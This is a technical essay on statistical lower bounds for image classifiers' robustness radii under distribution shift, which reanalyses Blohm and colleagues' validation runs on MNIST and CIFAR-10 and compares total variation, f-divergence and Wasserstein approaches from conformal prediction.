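A generative model is a neural network that learns to produce images resembling its training images. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses such models to estimate a classifier's average robustness. It calculates a certified lower bound on each generated image's distance to a label change, then averages these bounds. The distances are Euclidean, so the results are not comparable with L-infinity radii. The paper's theorem covers the mean over the distribution of images the generator produces. On CIFAR-10, the score ranks 17 networks in much the same order as attacks on real images do.

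If the generator never produces the most fragile 0.01% of images, mean robustness barely changes, but the lower-bound curve may lose the images that should have determined it. A good ranking by mean robustness is therefore weak evidence that generated images would give a valid lower bound.

Generated images can resemble real ones to a classifier and still differ from them systematically. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on CIFAR-10 alone. A second network could tell the generated images from real ones with more than 98% accuracy, but the two sets overlapped considerably in the internal features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. *GenSyn10* (2026) provides 60,000 images from three generators in the CIFAR-10 format, and classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 label them with up to 96.86%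 accuracy.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports a more worrying result, based on 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears recreated with a generator. The real and generated images appeared to occupy mostly separate regions, and a classifier could even be trained to be right about the generated images and wrong about the real ones. But when classifiers were trained normally on generated images, their error on generated images gave at least a rough indication of their error on real ones. Generated images may therefore work well in practice, but good results on them do not rule out bad results on real images.

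These studies measured accuracy, but a bound on the robustness radius depends on finer detail. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, point out that generative models compress images into features and easily filter out pixel-level variation. This is a problem for a bound on the L-infinity radius, which concerns small changes to pixels. The most direct check is to run the same oracle on generated images and held-out real ones, then plot both groups by confidence and radius. If the real images extend to smaller radii than the generated ones, the bound is too high, even if the two groups look the same.

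Some generated test sets serve other purposes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measures how accuracy falls as a disturbance in the image gradually gets stronger, and acknowledges that differences between real and generated images can bias the results. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) describes a search through edited captions for images that a model finds difficult. This is a good way to find failures, but because the search deliberately favours hard images, the share of failures among them does not estimate how often failures occur, and the theorem does not apply to such a sample.

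### Operational profiles

An operational profile gives the probability of each possible input when the system is in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from data by centring a small bell-shaped curve on each data point and averaging the curves. If the curves are Gaussian, drawing from this estimate means picking a data point at random and adding Gaussian noise. Blohm and colleagues' workaround does exactly this, with 8/256 as the width of each curve. Zhao and colleagues warn that the width has the largest effect on the accuracy of the estimate and is hard to choose for data with many dimensions. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they first compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile over those numbers.

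The profile can change the estimate a lot. Zhao and colleagues divide the space of compressed images into small regions and estimate how often the classifier gives a wrong label in each. On MNIST, the average over the regions they tested was 10.7%, but it fell to 3.7% when they weighted each region by its probability in the profile. On CIFAR-10, the two averages were nearly the same (23.8% and 23.4%). A badly wrong profile could therefore distort an MNIST estimate by a factor of about three.

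A longer account of the method, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), adds a 97.5% upper limit on the failure rate. The limit treats errors in the profile as negligible, so it would not reveal an inaccurate profile. That error would show up in use, when many images came from regions the profile had treated as rare. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile from incoming data and watching for sudden changes.

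They also assume that the dataset represents the system's future use, and they admit that it often doesn't, because developers collect balanced training data. They propose fitting the profile to images from actual operation instead, which need no labels. The lower-bound curve doesn't need labels either, so it could be estimated from such images too. A carmaker with a million unlabelled camera images, taken far enough apart to count as independent, would not need noise or a generator. It would only have to run the oracle. PGD took about five hours for a sample of that size on the largest network that Blohm and colleagues tested, with images the size of CIFAR-10's.

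## Allowing for a difference between the two distributions

Noisy copies, generated images and operational profiles all stand in for the images that a classifier will receive in use. If an evaluator knew how much the stand-in differed from the true source, she could weaken her guarantee by the right amount. Blohm and colleagues prove a theorem for this purpose, using total variation distance to measure the difference.

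### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (Λ) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that 60% of a carmaker's validation images show daylight, 30% dusk and 10% night, while images from cars on the road are 55% daylight, 30% dusk and 15% night. Suppose also that, within each lighting condition, images from the two sources have the same distribution. The event "the image shows night" has a probability of 0.10 in one distribution and 0.15 in the other. No event's probability differs by more, so the distance is 0.05. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image.

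The distance is also the smallest share of images that someone would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. Here, that means replacing five daylight images in every hundred with night images. The distance doesn't limit what the replacements look like, so at a distance of 0.001, one image in a thousand could be replaced with any image, including one with a high confidence and a robustness radius of almost zero.

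### The shift theorem

The evaluator draws independent images from the stand-in distribution, as many as the original theorem requires, and looks for corners of the chart that contain none of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in the true distribution for every empty corner with a confidence κ up to κ_max:

Pr(radius of X < ρ, given that the confidence of X ≥ κ) < (ε + Λ) ÷ (p_min − Λ).

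When Λ is 0, this is the original guarantee. The formula makes sense only if Λ is smaller than p_min.

The proof starts from two facts that the original theorem provides about the stand-in distribution. An empty corner has a probability below ε, and at least a share p_min of images reach the confidence level. Each fact bounds the probability of a single event, and that probability can differ by at most Λ between the two distributions.

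The numerator, the corner's probability in the true distribution, is therefore below ε + Λ. Blohm and colleagues express this by showing that an ε-net for the stand-in is an (ε + Λ)-net for the true distribution. The denominator, the share of confident images in the true distribution, is at least p_min − Λ. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives the formula. The permitted failure probability δ stays the same because it still covers only the chance of drawing an unlucky sample.

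The table shows the failure rates that the formula permits when ε is 0.0001. The column for a p_min of 0.01 corresponds to the published PGD setting.

| Λ | p_min = 0.01 | p_min = 0.05 | p_min = 0.10 | p_min = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.025% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.050% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| 0.002 | 26% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 0.53% |
| 0.005 | no information | 11% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
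| 0.014 | no information | 39% | 16% | 3.7% |

With a p_min of 0.01, the permitted rate reaches 100% at Λ = 0.00495. The guarantee is this sensitive because a corner may hold only one image in 10,000. A change to one image in 1,000 is ten times as large as that, and dividing by p_min multiplies the change by about 100.

Rare kinds of picture can produce a distance of this size even if the evaluator makes no mistake. Suppose a hundred rare kinds, like the white cats on snow, each make up one in 10,000 real pictures. A random split of 10,000 pictures will miss about 37 of them. If noisy copies of the other pictures never resemble the missing ones, Λ is at least 0.0037, and the formula permits a failure rate of 60%. The actual rate would be that high only if nearly all the missing pictures were confident and fragile, but the theorem has to cover that case.

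As the table shows, a larger p_min lets the guarantee tolerate a larger difference between the two distributions. It does not require a larger sample, but it lowers κ_max. With a p_min of 0.40, roughly the most confident 40% of images have no bound for their own confidence level. An evaluator can compute several columns of the table from one sample by finding κ_max for each p_min and dividing the permitted failure probability among the p_min values.

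The published auto_LiRPA setting permits 9.4% at Λ = 0.002 and 17% at Λ = 0.005. It does better than the PGD setting at those distances only because its p_min is 0.05 instead of 0.01. When both use a p_min of 0.05, the PGD sample does better at every distance.

The same facts give a tighter bound than the published formula, which adds Λ to the fragile confident images while removing Λ from the confident images as a whole. These cannot both happen, because any fragile confident image that is added also counts as a confident image. The most harmful shift replaces robust confident images with fragile confident ones. This leaves the size of the confident group unchanged, so the failure rate is below (ε + Λ) ÷ p_min. In the PGD setting, that is 11% at Λ = 0.001, 21% at 0.002 and 51% at 0.005. The bound reaches 100%, and so guarantees nothing, at Λ = 0.0099 instead of 0.00495, which means it still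 tolerates only a small difference between the distributions.

A shift weakens the guarantee for the whole curve much less. Falling below the curve is a single event, so a shift adds at most Λ to its probability, and the result is not divided by p_min. For a curve with 60 steps, the limit on the share of new images below it rises from 0.6% to 0.7% at Λ = 0.001, and to 1.1% at 0.005. An evaluator who suspects a modest shift should probably quote this guarantee, as long as she makes clear that it limits a share of all images rather than of confident ones.

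### Why Λ is hard to know

Blohm and colleagues give no value for Λ, and finding one would be difficult.

Comparing the pixels directly gives a Λ of 1, which is useless. An ordinary image file stores each brightness as one of 256 whole steps, but Gaussian noise is continuous, so a noisy value almost never lands exactly on a step. The event "every pixel value is a whole step" therefore has probability 1 for real images and 0 for noisy copies. This would not hold if the program rounded the noisy values to whole steps. The paper describes the noise but doesn't mention rounding or clipping (moving values below 0 or above 1 back into range), so anyone working out Λ would need to check the code for both.

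Rounding and clipping would not help much, though. MNIST digits have a black background, so the outermost ring of 108 pixels is nearly always entirely black. With noise of the published size, a black pixel is still black after rounding and clipping about 52% of the time, so all 108 stay black in roughly one noisy copy in 10^30. Checking whether the outer ring is black therefore separates real digits from noisy ones almost perfectly. For photographs, even repeatedly drawing the clean validation images puts Λ near 1, because every draw is one of the same 10,000 pictures and a new photograph almost never is.

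The bound may still hold. The theorem depends only on the distribution of confidences and radii, and a classifier might give noisy and clean images much the same values of both. Every region of the chart corresponds to some set of images, so the distance between the two distributions on the chart cannot exceed the distance between the distributions of the images themselves, and it can be far smaller. For example, in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the error of a simple method that predicts where a vehicle will be six seconds later. Boston and Singapore are very different places to drive, but in both cities 90% of predictions had an error of at most about 24 metres, and the two limits differed by only 0.2 metres.

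The proof compares the two distributions only on the corners of the chart and on the groups of images above each confidence level. An evaluator can therefore use a smaller Λ in the published formula, the largest difference on those regions alone. The better formula also needs agreement on the images that are both confident and robust. This restriction is important for repeated draws because a region made of 10,000 tiny dots, one around each validation image, could still separate the draws from new images, but the guarantee doesn't depend on such a region.

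Could 10,000 test images show that this smaller Λ is below 0.005? Even the distribution of confidence alone is too uncertain for that. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound limits the gap between the share of sampled images below a threshold and the true share, for all thresholds at once. For n images and 95% confidence, the largest gap is at most

√(ln(2/0.05) ÷ 2n),

which is 0.0136 for 10,000 images. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use the same bound to limit how far a guarantee can fall short with an unlucky calibration set.

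So even if the test images and the noisy copies had exactly the same spread of confidences, the distributions they came from could still differ by about 0.014, nearly three times the distance at which the published guarantee no longer guarantees anything. The error falls to 0.005 with about 74,000 test images and to 0.001 with 1.8 million. The corners also involve the radius, and including it makes the task harder.

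Chance differences of this kind affect the validation split too. Even without noise or systematic shift, the share of images above at least one confidence level is off by more than 0.008 in about half of all random samples of 10,000 images. A single Λ that covers every confidence level will therefore usually be too large for a p_min of 0.01, however well the evaluator chooses her noise.

Most of that uncertainty is irrelevant, because it comes from the middle of the distribution. If 1% of images reach a preset confidence level, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate that share to within about 0.2 percentage points. If none of the test images falls in a corner that the evaluator chose beforehand, the corner's probability is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The failure rate depends only on these two quantities, so an evaluator with 10,000 test images will learn more by measuring both directly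 than by estimating Λ and putting it into the formula.

### Shift in conformal prediction

Statisticians have worked on the same problem in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of labels containing the true label with a guaranteed probability, such as 90%. To calibrate the method, an evaluator gives each of a set of held-out labeled images a score, such as 1 minus the softmax value of the true label, and finds a threshold with about 90% of the scores at or below it. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

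These guarantees are about true labels, whereas Blohm and colleagues' theorem is about robustness radii. A prediction set can contain a photo's true label even if a tiny perturbation would change the classifier's prediction. The methods are still worth comparing because both kinds of guarantee come from a threshold on measured values, and a distribution shift can invalidate both in the same way.

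Clarke and Stellato use total variation distance in the simplest way, by subtracting it from the guaranteed probability. Their guarantee concerns programs that solve large planning problems, rather than labels or radii. These programs often find an excellent answer long before they can prove it is the best, so Clarke and Stellato train a network to decide when to stop. The answer is then within 0.1% of the best possible with 95% probability. If the new problems come from a distribution at distance Λ from the old one, the guarantee falls to 95% minus Λ.

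A distance of 0.01 thus weakens their guarantee by one percentage point but would make the PGD guarantee vacuous, because they permit failures in 5% of all cases, 500 times the ε of the PGD setting, and do not divide by the share of a small group. Total variation distance therefore works well for common events but poorly for rare ones.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use an f-divergence, which is stricter about rare events. It takes the ratio of each kind of case's frequency in the new distribution to its frequency in the old one, applies a convex function f, and averages the results over the old distribution. Cauchois and colleagues choose functions that grow faster than the ratio itself, so making a rare kind of case much more common counts as a large shift, and introducing a kind that the old distribution never produces counts as an infinite one.

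Their prediction sets are designed for every new distribution within a chosen divergence of the old one. The worst case turns out to be easy to compute. It is the ordinary threshold at a stricter level, which depends on f, the permitted divergence and the target probability, but not on the data. For the chi-squared divergence, where f(t) is ½(t − 1)², an event with probability β in the old distribution has a probability in the new one of at least

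β − √(2rβ(1 − β)),

where r is the permitted divergence. If r is 0.02, a 90% guarantee can fall to 84%. To keep it at 90%, the evaluator uses the threshold for 94.5%.

The same calculation also limits how much the probability of a rare event can grow. A corner with a probability of 0.0001 can reach at most 0.0021 when r is 0.02. A total variation limit would have to be 0.1 to include all the same distributions, and it would let the corner's probability rise to 0.1001. An f-divergence would therefore suit robustness bounds very well if the evaluator could believe its assumption. But if the validation split contains no white cats on snow, and real ones fall in a part of the chart that the noisy copies never reach, the divergence is infinite and no finite r is large enough.

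Cauchois and colleagues also propose ways to estimate how much shift to expect, but describe their approach as heuristic. They make a good case for expecting some shift. On nine regression datasets, they reweighted the test data towards one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Ordinary intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes often covered fewer, even when the reweighting was slight. They point out that randomly splitting one dataset forces the validation and test data to be alike, so the usual check overstates how well the intervals will cover future data.

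*Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) gives a related guarantee for average loss. It bounds the worst average loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution. The bound requires only the model's outputs, which makes it practical for large networks. The result does not directly address prediction sets or robustness radii, but an evaluator could in principle define the loss as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the average loss equals the violation rate.

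### Small changes to every image

Unlike total variation distance, which counts how many images change, a Wasserstein distance measures how far they move. Long and colleagues use the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the two distributions as closely as possible and takes the largest distance within any pair. For example, rounding moves each pixel value by at most half a step, or about 0.002. The total variation distance between continuous images and their rounded versions is 1, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.002.

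This measure suits the robustness radius unusually well. If every pixel value of an image changes by at most 0.002, its radius also changes by at most 0.002, assuming a perfect oracle. If the old and new images share a label, any image with a different label is at most 0.002 further from the new image than from the old one. If their labels differ, each has a radius of at most 0.002, so the radii still differ by at most 0.002.

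Confidence has no such limit, since a small movement can change it a lot in a steep network. But suppose the evaluator can show that it changes by at most c when the pixels move by at most η. If a new image has a confidence of at least κ and a radius below M(κ − c) − η, then its partner in the stand-in distribution has a confidence of at least κ − c and a radius below M(κ − c), which places it in an empty corner with probability below ε. So the evaluator can keep the same ε if she lowers the curve by η and reads it at κ − c, whereas a total variation shift would raise the permitted failure rate. She must also allow for c when she estimates the share of confident images.

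*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) addresses the steepness problem for prediction sets. Its score is based on the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The paper assumes a constant L such that moving an image by a given distance changes its margin by at most L times that distance. Coverage is the share of images whose prediction set contains the true label. Under this assumption, it falls by at most L times the shift times the highest density of the scores. Evaluators can bound L from the network's weights or estimate it from gradients.

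They changed the appearance of the test images and added increasingly strong noise. The target coverage was 80%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary calibration achieved 76% at the weakest noise level they list and 30% at the strongest. On MNIST, coverage fell from 72% to 24%. Their remedy recalibrates on unlabelled images from the new source, using the classifier's predictions as labels when its confidence is high and random labels otherwise. At the strongest noise level, this raised coverage to 78% on CIFAR-10, where the average prediction set contained nearly five of the ten labels, but to only 53% on MNIST.

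Wasserstein distances are useful for handling differences caused by rounding, compression or a slightly different camera sensor, but they don't help much with new subjects. Two unrelated photographs usually differ by a large part of the brightness range in at least one pixel, and an allowance of that size would reduce any realistic robustness bound to zero.

### A test on corrupted photographs

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a model in which every score can move by a small amount and a small share of scores can move anywhere. Long and colleagues extend the method so that its guarantee holds for most calibration samples, not just on average. They also adapt distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the threshold that works for the worst distribution within some distance of the sample.

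Long and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions at five levels of severity. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. The target was 90% coverage, but the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity of Gaussian noise to 50% at the highest.

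The table shows their results for the mildest level of motion blur. "Successful trials" are those in which the calibration sample led to at least 90% coverage. The guarantee for most calibration samples requires at least 90% of trials to succeed. The last column shows how often the prediction sets contained all 1,000 labels and were therefore useless.

| Method | Average coverage | Successful trials | Median labels per set | Useless sets |
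|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Wasserstein, conformal | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein, robust optimisation | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, conformal, guarantee on average | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, conformal, guarantee for most samples | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Lévy–Prokhorov, robust optimisation | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

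The Lévy–Prokhorov methods allowed every score to move by up to 0.002 and 2% of scores to move by any amount. The conformal version with the stronger guarantee therefore sets its threshold to cover about 95.4% of the calibration scores instead of 90%, then adds 0.002. Of the extra 5.4 percentage points, 2 allow for the shift and 3.4 allow for random variation in a calibration sample of 1,000. The allowance for random variation matters even without a shift. On clean photographs, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage, but only 55% of calibration samples gave at least 90% coverage.

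The shift-aware methods kept higher coverage than the ordinary one as the corruption grew, but coverage fell for all of them. The conformal Lévy–Prokhorov method with the stronger guarantee met its target at the two mildest levels of noise, blur and fog, after which its coverage declined. Coverage declined most slowly for robust optimisation under the same model, largely because it often included every label. Its scores cannot exceed 1, so adding a fixed margin to a threshold already close to 1 includes every label.

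The allowances were also better than an evaluator could expect to choose in practice. Long and colleagues used corrupted images with known labels to set the Lévy–Prokhorov allowances so that the method with the average guarantee would reach 90% coverage at the mildest severity. They say that all these methods need the size of the shift as an input, which is the same unknown as Λ in different units.

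In another of their experiments the score was a distance, like a robustness radius. They calibrated the vehicle predictions on cars driving straight and tested them on cars that were turning. Ordinary conformal prediction drew a circle of about 20 metres around each predicted position, and the circles contained 67% of the true positions instead of 90%. With suitable allowances for the shift, the shift-aware methods restored the coverage with circles of 30 to 37 metres. A circle can be made as large as necessary, but allowing for a shift lowers a bound on a robustness radius, which can't go below zero. If the bound is 0.03 and a plausible shift could change radii by 0.04, the allowance leaves no positive bound.

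## Checking the bound on held-out images

An evaluator who cannot quantify a shift can still look for its effect by running the same oracle on the test split and counting the violations. Blohm and colleagues did this 230 times with 40 networks. The number of violations stayed within the limits they derived from the guarantee in 211 runs and fell outside them in 19.

### Forty networks and 230 runs

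For MNIST, Blohm and colleagues used a small feed-forward design with 39,000 parameters and ConvBig, a convolutional design with 1.7 million. For CIFAR-10, they used ResNet20, with 272,000 parameters, and VGG11, with 9.5 million.

They trained each of four designs by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the official training set into five equal parts and training five networks, each on four parts with the fifth as its validation split. They did this once with standard training and once with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when a small perturbation changes its output (with penalty weight β = 6). This produced 40 networks in total.

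They then computed the bound three times for each ConvBig network and five times for each network in every other setting (a combination of design, training and oracle), with new draws and new noise each time. They tested the feed-forward networks with both PGD and auto_LiRPA as the oracle, the ConvBig networks only with auto_LiRPA, and the CIFAR-10 networks only with PGD. That gives ten settings, eight with 25 runs and two with 15. The average running times add up to about 330 hours on a single desktop computer.

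The 230 runs provide less evidence than 230 independent runs would. Runs for the same network and oracle use the same weights and validation images, and differ only in the draws and the noise. All 130 MNIST runs use the same 10,000 test digits, and all 100 CIFAR-10 runs use the same 10,000 test pictures. If two of the test digits are very fragile, they may turn up as violations in run after run.

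### The rate check and the count check

Blohm and colleagues prove one guarantee for groups of confident images and another for the whole curve, so they check each run in two ways.

The rate check is about groups. For every confidence level κ up to κ_max, it takes the test images that reach the level and finds the share that are too fragile:

(test images with confidence ≥ κ and radius < M(κ)) ÷ (test images with confidence ≥ κ).

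The worst violation rate is the largest of these shares over all the levels. A run passes if this rate is at most ε/p_min, which is 1% with PGD and 5% with auto_LiRPA.

The count check compares each test image with the bound at that image's confidence and counts the violations. Under the guarantee, the expected number of violations is below |M| × ε × 10,000, where |M| is the number of steps in the curve. With PGD, ε is 0.0001, so the limit is one violation per step.

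The curve built earlier from ten invented images shows how the checks differ. Its bound is 0.030 at confidences up to 0.70, 0.038 up to 0.84 and 0.060 up to 0.90, where the curve ends. A test image with a confidence of 0.88 and a radius of 0.035 falls below its own bound of 0.060, so it adds one to the count. In the rate check, its radius is below the bound at every level above 0.70 and up to 0.88. At lower levels the bound is only 0.030, which the radius exceeds, and at higher levels the image is no longer in the group. A second image with the same radius and a confidence of 0.97 has no bound of its own, so it never enters the count, but it raises the violation rate at every level above 0.70 and up to 0.90.

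Which check is harder to pass depends on the curve. The rate check applies the same 1% limit at every level, so at a level that 9,000 test images reach, a run could have 90 fragile images and still pass, even though the expected number under the guarantee is less than one. The rate check is therefore strict only near κ_max, where the group is small and two fragile images among 121 are enough to fail it. The count check is strict when the curve has few steps, because a curve with three steps is allowed only three violations among 10,000 images.

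Blohm and colleagues misstate the limit for auto_LiRPA. They write that they expect fewer than 10 violations per step, but their ε for that oracle is 0.0025, so their formula gives a limit of 25. (Ten would be right for an ε of 0.001.) The mistake affects two of the 19 flagged runs.

### Results by setting

The table gives the worst values that Blohm and colleagues report for each setting. The worst rate and the highest count in a row may come from different runs.

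| Network and training | Oracle | Worst violation rate | Limit on the rate | Most violations in one run | Steps of the curve | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, standard | auto_LiRPA | 0% | 5% | 0 | 13–15 | 25 of 25 |
| ConvBig, standard | auto_LiRPA | 0% | 5% | 0 | 5 | 15 of 15 |
| Feed-forward, TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 0.13% | 5% | 7 | 6–9 | 25 of 25 |
| ConvBig, TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 0.34% | 5% | 44 | 3–4 | 13 of 15 |
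| Feed-forward, standard | PGD | 0.02% | 1% | 2 | 38–46 | 25 of 25 |
| Feed-forward, TRADES | PGD | 1.65% | 1% | 4 | 14–22 | 19 of 25 |
| ResNet20, standard | PGD | 0.14% | 1% | 8 | 3 | 17 of 25 |
| VGG11, standard | PGD | 0% | 1% | 0 | 4–5 | 25 of 25 |
| ResNet20, TRADES | PGD | 0.15% | 1% | 4 | 24–42 | 25 of 25 |
| VGG11, TRADES | PGD | 1.70% | 1% | 9 | 26–60 | 22 of 25 |

Six of the ten settings have no flagged run, and three of those six have no violation of any kind. The paper doesn't list which check each flagged run failed, but the worst values are enough to determine this.

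The feed-forward network with TRADES and PGD never had more than four violations, and the limit for its shortest curve was 14, so all six flagged runs must have failed on the rate of violations rather than the number. The three flagged VGG11 runs must also have failed on the rate, because they had at most nine violations against a limit of at least 26. In both settings, the rate was too high only among the most confident images. Four violations exceed 1% of a group only if it has fewer than 400 images.

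That also explains why the same feed-forward networks passed all 25 runs with auto_LiRPA. The auto_LiRPA bound stops at a confidence level that at least 5% of images should reach, and the PGD bound failed at higher levels.

ResNet20 with standard training shows the opposite pattern. Its worst rate is about a seventh of the limit, so all eight flagged runs failed on the number of violations, which reached eight where the curve allowed three. The paper gives the limit on the count once as "at most" one per step and once as "less than" one, so it is unclear whether a run with exactly three violations passed. The curve may have so few steps because the attack moves in fixed steps of 0.1/256. If a network is so fragile that the smallest radii are only a few attack steps long, those radii can take only a few values.

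The two ConvBig runs also failed on the count, but only because of the slip. Their curves had three or four steps, so the limit in the text was 30 or 40 violations, and the worst run had 44. The formula gives a limit of 75 or 100. Both runs pass under the corrected limit, which brings the total to 213 of 230.

The 19 flagged runs come from between 6 and 12 of the 40 networks. The six feed-forward runs come from two networks, because Blohm and colleagues traced five of them to one split. The eight ResNet20 runs come from at least two networks, since each network had only five runs, and possibly from all five ResNet20 networks. The rest come from one to three VGG11 networks and one or two ConvBig networks. The number of networks is probably a better summary of the study than 19 out of 230 runs, since repeated runs on one network mostly give the same result.

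### How Blohm and colleagues read the flagged runs

The paper first discusses the size of the violations. Even in a flagged run, nearly all the test images lie above the curve, which still follows the lower edge of the data. As an example, the paper plots one of the three flagged VGG11 runs in full. The number of exceptions among the 10,000 images is seven in the text but five in the caption.

This is a fair point about how the network behaves, but it doesn't show that the guarantee holds. The guarantee is about rare images, so a failure would appear as a handful of exceptions.

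They find that five of the six flagged feed-forward runs come from a single validation split. They suggest that this split, after they added noise to it, may differ from the true distribution, and they report "a similar phenomenon" for ResNet20. They present this shift as one possible explanation and also mention the natural variance of their estimates.

Each split has five runs, so five flagged runs in one split means that every run on it failed. An unlucky set of draws is a poor explanation, because five independent sets would all have to be unlucky. But the five runs also share one trained network, so the network could be unusual rather than the split. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It compares ten networks per dataset, trained from different random seeds to the same accuracy, and reports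 that their certified local robustness varies extremely.

The comparison between the two settings is less exact than it sounds. Each split has only five runs, so the eight flagged ResNet20 runs must come from more than one split. The appendix that Blohm and colleagues cite for details contains scatter plots of single runs but no breakdown by split, so a reader would have to rerun the published code to see how the eight are distributed.

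Finally, they exclude both settings, which account for 50 of the 230 runs, and report that 5 of the remaining 180 runs (2.8%) failed. These 5 are the three VGG11 runs and the two ConvBig runs. They describe 2.8% as close to their δ of 1% and conclude that the method is "relatively resilient" to imperfect sampling.

Removing whole settings because they contain failures necessarily improves the result. It removes 36 runs that passed, but also a sixth feed-forward failure that did not come from the suspicious split. The table below shows how much the result depends on which runs are left out.

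| Runs left out | Flagged runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 230 | 8.3% |
| None, with the auto_LiRPA limit corrected | 17 of 230 | 7.4% |
| The one suspicious feed-forward split | 14 of 225 | 6.2% |
| That split and two ResNet20 splits, if all eight ResNet20 failures lie in two | 6 of 215 | 2.8% |
| Both settings, as in the paper | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Both settings, with the auto_LiRPA limit corrected | 3 of 180 | 1.7% |

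The published 2.8% is reasonable if the ResNet20 failures are concentrated in two splits, but too favourable otherwise. Checking this would require the per-split results.

The comparison with δ is also rough, because δ limits how often the bound is invalid, not how often a run is flagged. A run with a valid bound can be flagged if the test split is unrepresentative by chance, or pass with an invalid bound if the test images happen not to include cases where the bound fails. A share of flagged runs near 1% would be reassuring, but the theory does not predict it.

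### The 64 runs in the thesis

Blohm had already run a smaller version of the study for his thesis, in which 62 of 64 runs passed. He used three random splits and trained many networks on each, varying β from 0.001 to 20 on MNIST and from 0.1 to 2 on CIFAR-10. This design was usefully different because most runs tested a new network instead of repeating the draws for the same one.

| Dataset and oracle | Standard training | TRADES |
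|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 3 of 3 | 14 of 15 |
| MNIST, PGD | 3 of 3 | 34 of 35 |
| MNIST, Marabou | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| MNIST, auto_LiRPA | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The Marabou row is short because each run with that tool took about 60 hours.

Both flagged runs used PGD and exceeded the limit on the rate, which was 1.44% because the thesis used a larger ε. The rate was 1.92% for the MNIST network and 1.48% for the ResNet20 network. Both runs were well below the limit on the count, with five violations in the MNIST run (the limit was about 70 for 49 steps) and seven in the ResNet20 run (about 34 for 24 steps).

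Blohm plots the ResNet20 case and finds that exactly five fragile images push the rate over the limit. The rate is 1.48%, so the group contains about 338 images. With four fragile images, the rate would have been 1.18%, which is within the limit.

No split stands out in these runs. The flagged MNIST network shared its split with eleven other TRADES networks, all of which passed. If the split's images had made the bound fail, more than one of the twelve would probably have been flagged, though the bad split in the later study may have been a different kind of case.

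The thesis and the later paper also report different results for ResNet20 with standard training. In the thesis, the curves had 12 to 15 steps and at most two violations each, and all three runs passed. In the later study, the curves had three steps, and eight of 25 runs failed. A run with a longer curve can have more violations and still pass, so even the later study's worst run, which had eight violations, would have passed on a curve of 12 steps. But the networks also differed, because Blohm downloaded trained ResNet20 networks for the thesis and trained them for another 200 passes through the data, while the later study started from untrained ones. If the earlier training used all of CIFAR-10's training pictures, the networks had already seen the thesis's validation pictures, which would tend to make the bound too high, but all three runs still passed.

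The appendix also lists accuracy, which these checks do not measure. One ResNet20 network with standard training passed despite labelling only 48% of images correctly. Two MNIST networks with the largest β also passed, with accuracies of 58% and 65%, while most of the other MNIST networks exceeded 90%.

The bounds can still show how networks differ. For one pair of MNIST networks, Blohm found that adversarial training gave much larger radii at high confidence but standard training gave larger ones at low confidence, a reversal that a single average would not show.

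### Comparisons of whole robustness distributions

No later study seems to have repeated the check on new networks or datasets. The most similar studies compare the full distribution of radii in different groups of images.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measure each image's radius with a verification tool and study how the radii are distributed. They call the radius the critical ε, which is unrelated to the ε of an ε-net. In most cases, adversarial training significantly improved the distribution on both training and test images.

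This is useful evidence that the benefit of adversarial training carries over to new images. It does not show that the training and test radii have the same distribution, because training images could gain more than test images while both improve. The few smallest radii, which set the bound, can also differ even when the distributions agree almost everywhere else. An evaluator could adapt the method by plotting validation and test radii together and comparing the smallest ones, ideally for images classified with similar confidence.

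Bosman and colleagues also observe that most distributions of radii from adversarially trained networks are not log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the radii do not form a bell curve. For those networks, an evaluator has to find the very fragile images, because she cannot use a log-normal distribution to calculate how rare they are from a few hundred typical images. Exact verification takes a lot of computation, which limited how precisely Bosman and colleagues could measure the distributions on some networks for CIFAR and for German traffic signs.

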